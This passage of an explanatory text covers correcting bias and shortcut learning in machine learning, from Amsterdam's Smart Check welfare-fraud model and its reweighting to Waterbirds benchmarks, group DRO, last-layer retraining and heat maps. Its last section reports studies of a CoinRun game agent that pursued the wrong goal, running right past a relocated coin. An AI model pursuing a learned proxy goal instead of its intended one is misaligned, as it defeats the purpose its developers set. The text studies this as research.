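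The 60% could mean that caseworkers investigated Dutch applicants on weaker evidence and so found less, which would fit the caseworkers' record of wrongful flags. It could also mean that investigators judged the same mistake more harshly when a foreigner made it, and the training data would look the same in either case.

### Choosing a measure of fairness

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures in the table, but harder on Dutch applicants by the fourth, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The city decided to equalise the false positive share so that every group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. It considered the false discovery rate too narrowly focused on efficiency.

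These measures conflict whenever the groups have different rates of real errors. Suppose a corrected model flags 30% of the people with nothing wrong and 50% of the people with errors, whatever their nationality. Of 1,000 Dutch applicants, 530 have nothing wrong and 470 have errors, so the model flags 159 wrongly and 235 correctly. Of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, 400 have nothing wrong and 600 have errors, so it flags 120 wrongly and 300 correctly. The false positive rates are now equal, but the false discovery rates are 40% for Dutch applicants and 29% for non-Dutch applicants, a gap of almost 12 points, compared with 6 in the original model. The share of all applicants wrongly flagged also differs, at 15.9% for Dutch applicants and 12.0% for non-Dutch applicants, so the Dutch now fare worse.

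An imperfect model cannot satisfy all the definitions of bias at once when the share of people with errors differs between groups. Lighthouse Reports go further and argue that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another, but the mathematics doesn't support this. A much better model that flagged 90% of people with errors and 5% of the rest in both groups would narrow the gap on all four measures in the table. But reweighting adds no new information about applicants, so it was unlikely to help Amsterdam's developers avoid the trade-off.

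### What the reweighting changed

The developers knew that the project would end if they couldn't correct the bias. They gave more weight to Western applicants labelled "investigation-worthy" and to non-Western applicants without that label, and less weight to the other two combinations. They aimed to remove the link between nationality and the label, as reweighting did for the robot's pedestrians, so that traits that only indicate that somebody is non-Western would no longer help to predict the label.

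After retraining, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of people with Western and non-Western nationalities, and it was equally likely to wrongly flag Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In the city's internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city claimed in the register that the model treated groups more equally than the city's existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

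The journalists' own tests produced less favorable results. The gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The bias against men, which the developers had not tried to correct, remained. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and the reweighting widened that gap. The city hadn't noticed because its bias analysis did not include whether applicants had children.

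(These "after" figures are somewhat shaky. The city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some of the results it sent to the journalists differed from its own bias report by more than rounding. The overall pattern was the same.)

### How a correction for one group can hurt another

The table uses invented numbers to illustrate how this can happen. Each of four groups has 100 applicants, all with nothing wrong in their applications. The table gives the number in each group that three versions of a model would wrongly flag.

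| Group of 100 | Original | Equalised by nationality | Equalised by nationality and parenthood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western parents | 14 | 24 | 20 |
| Western, no children | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Non-Western parents | 20 | 16 | 10 |
| Non-Western, no children | 20 | 14 | 20 |

The original model wrongly flags 40 non-Western applicants and 20 Western ones. The first correction brings both numbers to 30. But nationality isn't one of the model's inputs, so the correction can only shift flags towards applicants with traits that are common among Western applicants with errors. If parents often share those traits, they receive most of the extra flags. In this example, the original model wrongly flags 34 parents and 26 people without children, and the corrected model flags 40 and 20. The gap between them grows from 8 people to 20, but an audit by nationality would show no remaining gap.

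Equalising by parenthood as well (last column) brings the totals for parents and people without children to 30 each. But Western parents are still twice as likely to be flagged wrongly as non-Western parents, while among people without children, non-Western people are twice as likely to be flagged wrongly.

Before the pilot, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned officials in a letter that reweighting might reduce bias against migrants overall while the model still discriminated against smaller groups, such as migrant women or migrant women in certain postcodes. Such biases are hard to find because the groups shrink as more characteristics are combined. For example, five yes-or-no characteristics divide 1,600 applicants into 32 groups of 50 people on average. If the model wrongly flags 10% of the applicants, that is an average of five people per group.

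### The live pilot

The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023 (accounts differ on the exact months) and covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than foreign ones. It was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children than those without.

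The journalists and the City of Amsterdam disagree about whether the model did better than the caseworkers. The journalists report that it flagged more people than the old process and was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The city reports in its project overview that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts can't both be right if they use the same baseline, because more flags with the same success rate means more wrongful flags.

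The pilot's design made this hard to settle. According to the Pulitzer Center story, a human reviewed the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left nothing to compare it with. The accounts may differ because, according to the register, employees checked applications after the model had flagged them. That human review doesn't show whom a caseworker would have picked without the model. A better pilot would have had caseworkers screen every application without seeing the score, then investigated everyone flagged by the model or a caseworker, plus a random sample of the rest.

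In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city had required that the model not discriminate unintentionally, and he could not be certain that it met this condition. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, also said the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. De Koning and others on the team wanted about twelve more months to test and refine it. The city council backed Groot Wassink's decision in April 2024.

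### Why the bias reversed

Nobody has established why the reversal for women occurred, but the simplest explanation is chance. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a rate 22% higher would mean about 98 wrongly flagged women. Even if the model treated men and women identically, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in six. With twice as many wrongful flags in each group, it would occur about one time in thirty. The reversal could therefore be noise, depending on totals that the published accounts don't give. The city's verdict of "inconclusive" fits this evidence better than the claim that a new bias was proven.

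The pilot may also have been biased against Dutch applicants because its applicants differed from the people in the training data. The developers chose their weights to cancel the bias in one set of data. If the traits that had raised foreign applicants' scores were less common among the people who applied in 2023, the same weights would overcorrect and leave Dutch applicants worse off. This is more likely because the training data contained only people the city had already investigated, whereas the pilot scored everyone who applied. The robot had a similar problem when it moved to a street that nobody had recorded.

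Scoring the pilot applications with the original model too would help. If it also wrongly flagged more Dutch applicants, the applicants or the labels had changed. If it still wrongly flagged more foreigners, the reweighting would be the more likely cause. The comparison would be incomplete, though, because the city knows the outcome only for applications that somebody investigated.

The labels may also have shifted, because employees decide whether a flag was wrong, and those checking live applications may apply a different standard from those re-examining old ones. The pilot's bias matched the caseworkers' bias, against women and Dutch nationals, perhaps because city employees are quicker to clear these two groups after a flag. That would make flags against them look mistaken whether the model or a caseworker raised them. It would not explain why the earlier re-examination found the opposite,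 unless the employees or their standards had changed in between.

The choice of fairness measure is a weaker explanation, because the reversal appeared in the same measure that the city had equalised, the share of each group's applicants who are wrongly flagged. This share does depend on how common errors are in applications, but that would have shifted the result in the opposite direction. In data where 53% of Dutch and 40% of non-Dutch applicants have nothing wrong, equal shares of 15% mean that the model flags 28% of the blameless Dutch applicants and 37% of the blameless non-Dutch applicants. Nearly all ordinary applicants are blameless, so among them the same model would wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants more often, but in the pilot it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often.

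Lighthouse Reports suspect that the model flagged too many applicants overall because its threshold of 0.56 was too low for the real population. In training data where half the cases have the label, a score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27 to 1. If only 7% of applicants deserve investigation, and the variables are as informative as before, the odds fall to about 0.1 to 1, or a probability of 9%. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but there is no particular reason to expect that it would have made them fair.

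### Whether the city should have tried

In March 2022, before any training data was reweighted, the Participation Council wanted the project stopped. The council was an advisory body of up to 15 people, including benefit recipients and their advocates. It argued that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, and that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city responded by removing age and some other variables. This addressed the objection about age but not the one about personal data, which would apply even to a perfectly unbiased model.

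De Zwart also thought the city had shown too little benefit to justify the risk, and the pilot's results largely supported his view. He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply.

The developers' best argument, made by Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, is that stopping it was a decision to return to caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured and done nothing to correct. Amsterdam has promised a report on that bias and has postponed it several times. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than humans. The complaint about the city is fair, but it would be a stronger argument for Smart Check if the model had clearly outperformed the caseworkers. Cor Veenman of the Dutch research institute TNO remarks in TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026) that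 an algorithm with no bias and no results "also fails its purpose". By the journalists' account, Smart Check fell short on both bias and results, after the city had spent roughly €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said in 2025 that it would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

### Correcting for nationality requires data on nationality

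The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) attributes bias in many cases to models that use sensitive information such as age or gender. Smart Check did not use nationality, but its developers needed the nationality of each applicant in the training data to set the weights, and of each applicant in the pilot to discover that the bias had reversed. If a city deletes such data to protect people, it also loses the means of checking how its model treats them.

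EU law restricts this use. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion and health, unless an exception applies. Nationality, gender and age fall under the ordinary rules, although sorting people into "Western" and "non-Western" comes close to recording ethnic origin. The GDPR also limited the outside audit. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the city could not share data on how the model had scored real people, so the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them and returned only totals.

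The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024 after the pilot had ended, added an exception for bias correction. Article 10(5) of the 2024 text lets providers of high-risk systems, which include those for assessing eligibility for public benefits, process special-category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider has to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

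In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so anyone planning a correction like Amsterdam's would need to check the amended wording before relying on the 2024 text.

The duty to delete creates a problem in a case like this one. After the reweighting, Amsterdam had good reason to believe it had corrected the bias. If it had then stopped recording nationality, nobody would have seen the reversal.

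## Bird photographs with misleading backgrounds: testing the retraining methods

Amsterdam's developers never found out why their correction went wrong, partly because nobody knew for certain which applications contained real errors. Researchers who compare correction methods avoid this problem by putting a known shortcut into the data. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, which became a standard test. They cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from another. A network has to decide whether each bird is a waterbird, such as a gull, or a landbird, such as a woodpecker. In most of the pictures the background matches the type of bird, so the network can classify them from the background alone.

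### Four groups of pictures

| Group | Training pictures | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |

The background matches the bird in 4,555 of the 4,795 pictures, or 95%, the same figure as for the delivery robot's pedestrians. A network could therefore score 95% using only the background, but it would misclassify every bird in the last two groups.

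Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on these pictures in the ordinary way. The model was 97.3% accurate on new pictures with the same mix of groups, but only 60.0% accurate on its worst group, waterbirds on land. Getting 40% of that group wrong lowers the average by less than half a percentage point.

The counts also show why waterbirds on land are so difficult to classify. Only 1.6% of the birds on land backgrounds are waterbirds, while 15% of the birds on water backgrounds are landbirds. A network that uses the background therefore needs much stronger evidence from the bird itself to recognise a gull in a forest than to recognise a woodpecker over a lake.

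### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, where the loss of a picture measures how far the network's prediction is from the label:

minimise (1/n) × Σ loss, summed over all n pictures

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise the maximum over groups g of (1/n_g) × Σ loss, summed over the n_g pictures in group g

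Suppose the average loss is 0.05 for landbirds on land and 1.5 for waterbirds on land, and the other two groups stay below 0.75. A change to the network would lower the loss for waterbirds on land to 0.75 but raise the loss for landbirds on land to 0.07. Ordinary training would not make this change, because it adds about 70 (3,498 × 0.02) to the total loss from landbirds on land and removes only 42 (56 × 0.75) from waterbirds on land. Group DRO would, because the highest group loss falls from 1.5 to 0.75. In practice, the training program keeps a weight for each group and raises it while that group's loss is high.

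The first results were uneven. The table shows test accuracy on Waterbirds under three sets of training conditions.

| Training | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard settings | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty on large weights | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% |
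| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% |

With standard settings, both networks classified every training picture correctly. Even the worst group's training loss was then close to zero, so group DRO had little left to improve. It helped somewhat on Waterbirds, but not at all on a set of celebrity photographs, where both methods scored 41.1% in the worst group. The task there was to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut was the person's sex. Byrd and Lipton met the same obstacle when they reweighted the examples for a large network.

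Sagawa and colleagues avoided this problem by preventing the network from fitting every picture, either by penalising large weights 10,000 times more heavily than usual or by ending training early. The network then had to make some mistakes, and where it made them depended on the training objective. Ordinary training concentrated them in the smallest group, where they had little effect on the average, and its worst-group accuracy collapsed. Group DRO kept the rare groups accurate, and its average accuracy was at most about a point lower than that of ordinary training under the same conditions.

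Accuracy also falls more for small groups when the network moves from training pictures to new ones. With the strong penalty, it dropped by 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group and 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training pictures in the group and C is chosen by experiment. The amount added is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training gives the waterbirds more weight.

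All this requires somebody to record the group of every training picture. That takes no extra work on Waterbirds, because the researchers chose the backgrounds, but it would take a lot of work on a dataset such as a large collection of online comments in which the shortcut is any mention of a religion or ethnic group.

### Training twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use the network's own mistakes to find the rare groups. They first train a network in the ordinary way, but only briefly, and collect the training pictures that it still gets wrong. They then train a second network and count each of those pictures λ times:

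minimise λ × Σ loss over the first network's mistakes + Σ loss over all other pictures

If the first network relied entirely on the background, it would misclassify exactly the 240 pictures with misleading backgrounds. Setting λ to 19 would make the waterbirds on land count as 1,064 pictures, against 1,057 on water, and the landbirds on water count as 3,496, against 3,498 on land. The background would then be almost useless for predicting the type of bird, and this would not require labeling any backgrounds in the training set.

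A real first network also gets blurred or mislabelled pictures wrong, and those then count λ times too. If it trains for too long, it gets every training picture right and leaves no mistakes to collect. Liu and colleagues choose the stopping point and λ by checking worst-group accuracy on a validation set, a smaller set of pictures kept aside for choosing settings. They found that the method depends on having group labels for these pictures, so somebody still has to know what the shortcut is.

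The method was tested on Waterbirds, the celebrity photographs and two text datasets. Across the four datasets, it raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 percentage points over ordinary training and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. It closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO.

### Retraining only the last layer

ResNet-50 turns a picture into 2,048 numbers, called features. Its last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, much as the robot does with its two signals. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that ordinary training produces features of both the bird and the background. If the bird's features are already there, the network only needs better weights for them.

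The method, called deep feature reweighting, has two stages. The first is ordinary training on all the data, without group labels. The second keeps the features fixed, throws away the last layer and trains a new one on a small set with equal numbers from every group:

minimise Σ loss(w · features, label) over the balanced set, changing only the weights w

In the balanced set, the background predicts the right bird type only half the time, so its features no longer help the classifier, just as the pedestrians' weight fell to ln 1 = 0 after reweighting. The new layer is a logistic regression, which takes little computing to train. Finding the data can be harder. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes the requirement as a small dataset that the spurious features do not affect. A balanced set drawn from the Waterbirds training data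 could contain at most 224 pictures, 56 from each group.

### The three methods under the same conditions

The original results are hard to compare because the researchers used different settings and reported different averages. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) re-ran all three methods three times each with the same network and optimizer. The car images come from Li and colleagues, who pasted cars onto misleading backgrounds beside misleading objects.

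| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | Blond hair | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.1% | 44.8% | 20.0% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set, for tuning | 80.6% | 49.8% | 71.2% |
| Group DRO | Every training picture | 86.3% | 87.6% | 80.5% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Small balanced set | 92.2% | 89.9% | 86.9% |

(The figures are worst-group accuracy.)

Deep feature reweighting performed best on all three, although it needs far fewer labels than group DRO. One likely reason is that its second stage can use pictures that the network has not already memorised. Group DRO did better on one of two further tests, a set of AI-generated dog pictures with misleading locations. Just Train Twice scored slightly below ordinary training on that set.

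These figures should be checked independently, because Alavi proposes a rival method and discloses that AI tools helped with nearly all of the work, including the proofs, code and interpretation of results. The baseline also differs between laboratories. Ordinary training of ResNet-50 on Waterbirds reached 74.1% accuracy in the worst group in Alavi's tests and 60.0% in those of Sagawa and colleagues, so a method could appear to gain 14 points only because its baseline came from another paper.

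All three methods need at least some examples from the rare groups. Alavi also trained networks on 8,000 pictures of cats and dogs with four planted shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint pattern. Each shortcut matched the correct animal in 95% of pictures, so all four would be wrong together in about six pictures per million. Ordinary training scored 99.2% on familiar pictures and 0% in the worst group. In that group, deep feature reweighting scored 43.6%, group DRO 34.4% and Just Train Twice 0.2%.

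### Damage outside the last layer

Retraining the last layer works only if the earlier layers have kept the useful features. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how well the earlier layers keep them. They divided networks into six blocks of layers and trained them in pairs, one on clean pictures and one on pictures with a shortcut. They shared some blocks between the two networks to see what happened when different parts of a network learned from different data.

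In this version of Waterbirds, the background matched the bird in more than 99% of the misleading training pictures. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, misclassified 2.1% of clean test pictures after training on clean pictures and 18.2% after training on misleading ones. Training only the last layer on clean pictures left about a third of the extra errors. Training the block before it on clean pictures as well left about 5% of the extra errors.

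In the reverse experiment, training the last layer on misleading pictures did almost no damage if the earlier layers had learned from clean ones. The shortcut therefore can't be a fault of the last layer alone, even though changing that layer removes much of its effect. Tsoy and Konstantinov found that earlier blocks mostly pick up the misleading feature, while later ones lose the features of the bird. No single block accounted for the whole shortcut in any of their networks. Each block's share varied with the dataset and the type of network, so there is no general rule for which layers to retrain.

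One option is to train the new last layer on features selected from every layer of the network. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) did this in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* and improved worst-group accuracy on several standard tests. The method can recover a feature that the network computed and then discarded, but not one that it never learned. Alavi's cat-and-dog network, which started from scratch, reached 71.3% accuracy in the worst group when the whole network was trained on corrected pictures, but only 19.0% when the last layer alone was.

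### Why correcting one shortcut can expose another

Li and colleagues used the name "Whac-A-Mole" for the effect in which reducing the harm from one misleading cue can increase the harm from another. In their car pictures, a method that reduced the harm from misleading backgrounds more than doubled the harm from misleading objects. Alavi saw a similar effect on the same pictures with Just Train Twice, which closed the gap for backgrounds but widened the gap for objects to 16.4 points.

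Alavi's explanation uses the same arithmetic as the delivery robot example. Suppose a picture contains three independent signals. The bird has a weight of 2.5. The background is right 95% of the time and has a weight of 2.9. A photographer's watermark is right 90% of the time and has a weight of 2.2. A signal adds its weight to the total if it points to the right answer and subtracts it if it points to the wrong one. The network is right if the total is positive. Correcting a shortcut sets its weight to zero. The table gives the totals for pictures in which the bird points to the right answer.

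| What misleads | No correction | Watermark corrected | Background corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Background only | 1.8 | −0.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Watermark only | 3.2 | 5.4 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| Both | −2.6 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 2.5 |

Before any correction, the network correctly classifies a bird on a misleading background because the watermark happens to support the bird. Correcting the watermark removes that support, and the total falls from 1.8 to −0.4. The background's weight has not changed, whereas the robot's microphone gained weight when the developer deleted the pedestrian signal.

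Each added correction raises the worst group's total, the lowest in each column, even when it lowers another group's. In this example, correcting the background alone is enough because the bird has more weight than the watermark.

Alavi tested the idea on pictures of birds pasted onto real landscapes, with the background and a watermark as two shortcuts. Replacing the background in every training picture with a random one, while keeping the label, raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 66.5% to 93.4%. But accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Correcting only the watermark raised worst-group accuracy to 85.8%, but accuracy fell from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. Correcting both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

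Edits like these can go wrong, especially when software makes them automatically. If an edit changes the bird but keeps the old label, the network learns to treat the bird as less reliable evidence. In the example above, a weight of 2.5 means that the bird matches the label in 92.4% of pictures. Once the developer has corrected the background, the bird only has to be more reliable than the watermark, which matches in 90%. But if the edits swap in a bird of the other type in 3% of pictures, the bird's reliability falls to 0.924 × 0.97 + 0.076 × 0.03 = 0.899, just below the watermark's.

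Results on the real pictures were similarly sensitive to faulty edits. When only the background was corrected, making 5% of the edits faulty cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. When both shortcuts were corrected, the network tolerated more faulty edits, but at 20% it gave the more common answer every time. Alavi had predicted limits of 10% and 50% before the experiment and lowered them to 3% and 21% afterwards to allow for the rarity of waterbirds. The revised limits fit the results but still need testing on new data.

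Exact edits also require pictures assembled from separate parts. On the original Waterbirds, Alavi's method reached 94.0% with exact edits and 80.0% with edits from an image generator. On the celebrity photographs, the method with generated edits did slightly worse than ordinary training. The generator rarely damaged the main object, but it often left the shortcut in place. Depending on the dataset, only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed an automatic check had changed the background.

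### Fifty counterexamples

In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a network that had learned a shortcut, using a handful of new examples. They first trained a ResNet-18 normally on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, then continued training with a faint 4 × 4 patch in the corner of every car picture. When they added the patch to 9,000 test pictures of things other than cars, the network's answer changed in 33.5% of cases, a sensitivity of 0.335, compared with 0.012 before the training with the patch.

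The correction used 50 pictures. About half showed objects other than cars, with the patch added and the true labels kept, and the rest showed cars without the patch. The network trained on these pictures for five passes, along with 5,000 of its old training pictures in each pass. Its sensitivity fell to about 0.101, and its accuracy on clean car pictures rose from 48.3% to 80.5%.

More than a third of that improvement came from continued training on ordinary pictures. In a control run, the network trained on the same 50 pictures without patches, and its sensitivity still fell by 0.087, compared with 0.234 with the patches. The counterexamples did better than the control in all five networks that Zhang and colleagues tested, which is encouraging, but five is a small sample.

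| Correction pictures | Sensitivity afterwards | Sensitivity after the control |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.198 | 0.247 |
| 50 | 0.101 | 0.248 |
| 200 | 0.058 | 0.257 |

Even with 200 pictures, the network was nearly five times as sensitive to the patch as the clean network. In the control, additional ordinary pictures barely helped. A simulated search for the best of many possible experiments had a similar result. The search program wrongly ranked one region above another in all 19 runs studied. Ten random measurements corrected none of these rankings, while five measurements from the neglected region corrected all of them.

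In both experiments, the researchers knew the error in advance and chose evidence that contradicted it. Developers facing an unknown shortcut wouldn't know which 50 pictures to collect.

### What heat maps can miss

People often look for an unknown shortcut by drawing a heat map, which colours each pixel by its influence on the network's score. One simple way to measure that influence is to calculate how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. Heat maps are a form of input attribution, like Shapley values. A map that highlights the lake behind a gull is useful to somebody who already suspects the background. But a heat map shows only where the influential pixels are, so the viewer has to work out what information the network used from them.

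A shortcut is difficult to spot on a heat map when it has no location of its own. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, planted such a shortcut by filtering a narrow band of fine detail out of entire eye scans. Their network learned to associate the filter with drusen, small deposits under the retina. A heat map that highlighted the retina would probably reassure a doctor, because the disease is there, even if the network had relied on the filter. The same could happen with a chest X-ray if the network used signs of the patient's sex, since those signs lie across the chest.

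In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on pictures with planted shortcuts. They then tested whether heat maps and other explanations would reveal the shortcuts to somebody who didn't know what to look for. The explanations were ineffective, especially for shortcuts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heat maps also sometimes pointed to a shortcut that the network was not using.

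Changing the suspected variable is more reliable, but it requires knowing which variable to suspect, and it can fail when there are several shortcuts. Alavi trained networks on pictures with eight shortcuts and changed one at a time. The other seven were usually enough to keep the decision the same, so in three of five runs a test that counted changed decisions found none of the shortcuts. Measuring the change in the score instead detected all eight.

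### Making a before-and-after test fair

The choice of test pictures can determine whether a correction appears necessary. Müller and Berens trained networks to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, using training pictures selected so that the patient's sex predicted the diagnosis in 95% of them. They used three test sets: the original, a balanced set in which sex was unrelated to the diagnosis, and an inverted set in which the training pattern was reversed. The first three columns give AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

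| Training | Original | Balanced | Inverted | Sex identifiable from disease features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalanced | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Rebalanced, features separated | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |

The ordinary network's score was the same on the original and balanced sets, so comparing only those two would have suggested that it didn't use the patient's sex. On the inverted set, it did worse than guessing. Rebalancing, which repeated pictures from the rare combinations, reversed most of this drop.

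For the last column, Müller and Berens reserved part of the network's internal features for the disease and tested whether another program could identify the patient's sex from them. After rebalancing alone, the program was right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a penalty for statistical dependence between the disease features and the sex features reduced this to 54% and hardly changed the AUC. Information about sex that remains in the disease features does no harm while the last layer doesn't use it, but it could affect the predictions again if somebody retrains that layer on skewed data.

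A fair test also needs a comparison network that gets the same extra training and has its settings chosen just as carefully. Without this control, Zhang and colleagues would have credited the counterexamples with the whole reduction in sensitivity. They also needed the clean network to show that the reduced sensitivity, 0.101, was still well above the clean network's 0.012. To check for side effects, they gave the clean network the same updates, and no run lost more than one percentage point of overall accuracy. But part of that check used test pictures they had already used to choose settings in an earlier version of the experiment, so it was not a fully held-out test.

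The right target is not always zero influence. Gao, Gales and Knill (2026), in *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers*, studied programs that grade learners' spoken English. Better speakers do tend to say more, and the number of words has a rank correlation of 0.66 with human examiners' scores. A program that ignored length would throw away real evidence, while one that overweights it rewards people for talking on and on. (Gao and colleagues cite an essay that repeated the same paragraphs 37 times and got the highest possible score from a grading program and the lowest from a human reader.)

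Their training objective rewards agreement with the examiners and penalises correlation with length:

minimise −ρ(predicted score, examiners' score) + λ × ρ(predicted score, number of words)

Here ρ is the rank correlation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers can raise λ until the program's scores depend on length about as much as the examiners' do. To check for side effects, Gao and colleagues also measured the correlation with a variable they had not targeted, the speech-recognition software's confidence in its transcription. They report that the penalty had little effect on correlations with such unrelated variables. If it had weakened those correlations just as much, the program might simply have become worse at grading.

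## A game-playing agent that ran to the right instead of to the coin

Bird classifiers learn from pictures labeled with the right answers. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions and occasionally receives a number called a reward. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called a policy, and training adjusts the policy so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. Like a classifier, an agent can rely too much on one variable, and it may then skillfully pursue the wrong goal.

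The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game that OpenAI built to test agents on unfamiliar levels. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* explains that each level has obstacles and a single coin at the end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The agent started on the left and received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. It became good at the game. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end.

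### Two goals with the same reward

A simplified version of the training rule shows why more practice would not have helped:

change in policy = step size × Σ reward × (the direction that makes the episode's actions more likely)

If a programmer had rewarded the agent for reaching the right-hand end of the level instead of the coin, the agent would have earned 10 in the same training episodes and nothing in the others, because the coin always lay at that end, next to a wall. The goal affects training only through the reward, so both versions of the game would produce agents with identical weights if training began from the same random starting point. This would still be true with ten times as many levels of this kind.

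The agent then learns whichever behaviour is easier to learn. Running right was probably easier because it doesn't require finding the coin on the screen. Moving the coin separates the two goals, and this is a counterfactual test because the rest of the game stays the same.

Langosco and colleagues plot their failure rates without printing the numbers, but *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports exact figures from a repeat of the experiment. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. A program that chose randomly between three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%, so most of the coins the agent got must have been in its path. The 3.63 percentage point difference could come from the agent dodging monsters and lava better. In one level, the agent repeatedly jumped against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain view behind it.

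In the original paper, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy would miss the coin if it could not detect it. Their agent missed it less often than that, so the coin may have had a little influence on its behavior.

The agent's network had two outputs, one that chose actions and one that predicted future reward. Heat maps of the reward prediction highlighted the wall at the end of the level much more than the coin, which suggested that the agent was heading for the wall. But further tests of its behaviour supported "move right" over "move to the wall". The two outputs had learned different shortcuts, so a developer who relied on the heat maps would have identified the wrong one.

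### Moving some of the coins in training

Langosco and colleagues revised the training data by placing the coin at random in a small share of the levels, and they trained a separate agent for each share. Agents trained with randomly placed coins in just 2% of levels missed far fewer coins in the test, and larger shares reduced the failures further. The researchers separately counted episodes in which the agent died or got stuck, because those failures reflect a lack of skill rather than a wrong goal.

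Placing the coin randomly in only 2% of the training levels had a surprisingly large effect. If an agent that runs right misses 44.5% of randomly placed coins, as Armstrong and colleagues' crude program did, it loses the reward in only 0.9% of all training levels. Its average reward would fall from 10 to about 9.91, assuming it never dies. The 5% of Waterbirds pictures with misleading backgrounds did much less to correct the network trained on them. One possible reason is that a network can memorise 56 pictures of waterbirds on land, while memorising routes through 2,000 game levels may be harder than learning to go to the coin.

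Randomizing the coin's position over part of the level can be enough. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, placed coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere. In a maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it went to that corner even after they moved the cheese. Varying the cheese's position over a wider area around the corner during training helped, but the agent kept relying on the location until that area was quite large. A developer can't assume that the amount of variation that fixed one game will fix another.

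### Colour against shape

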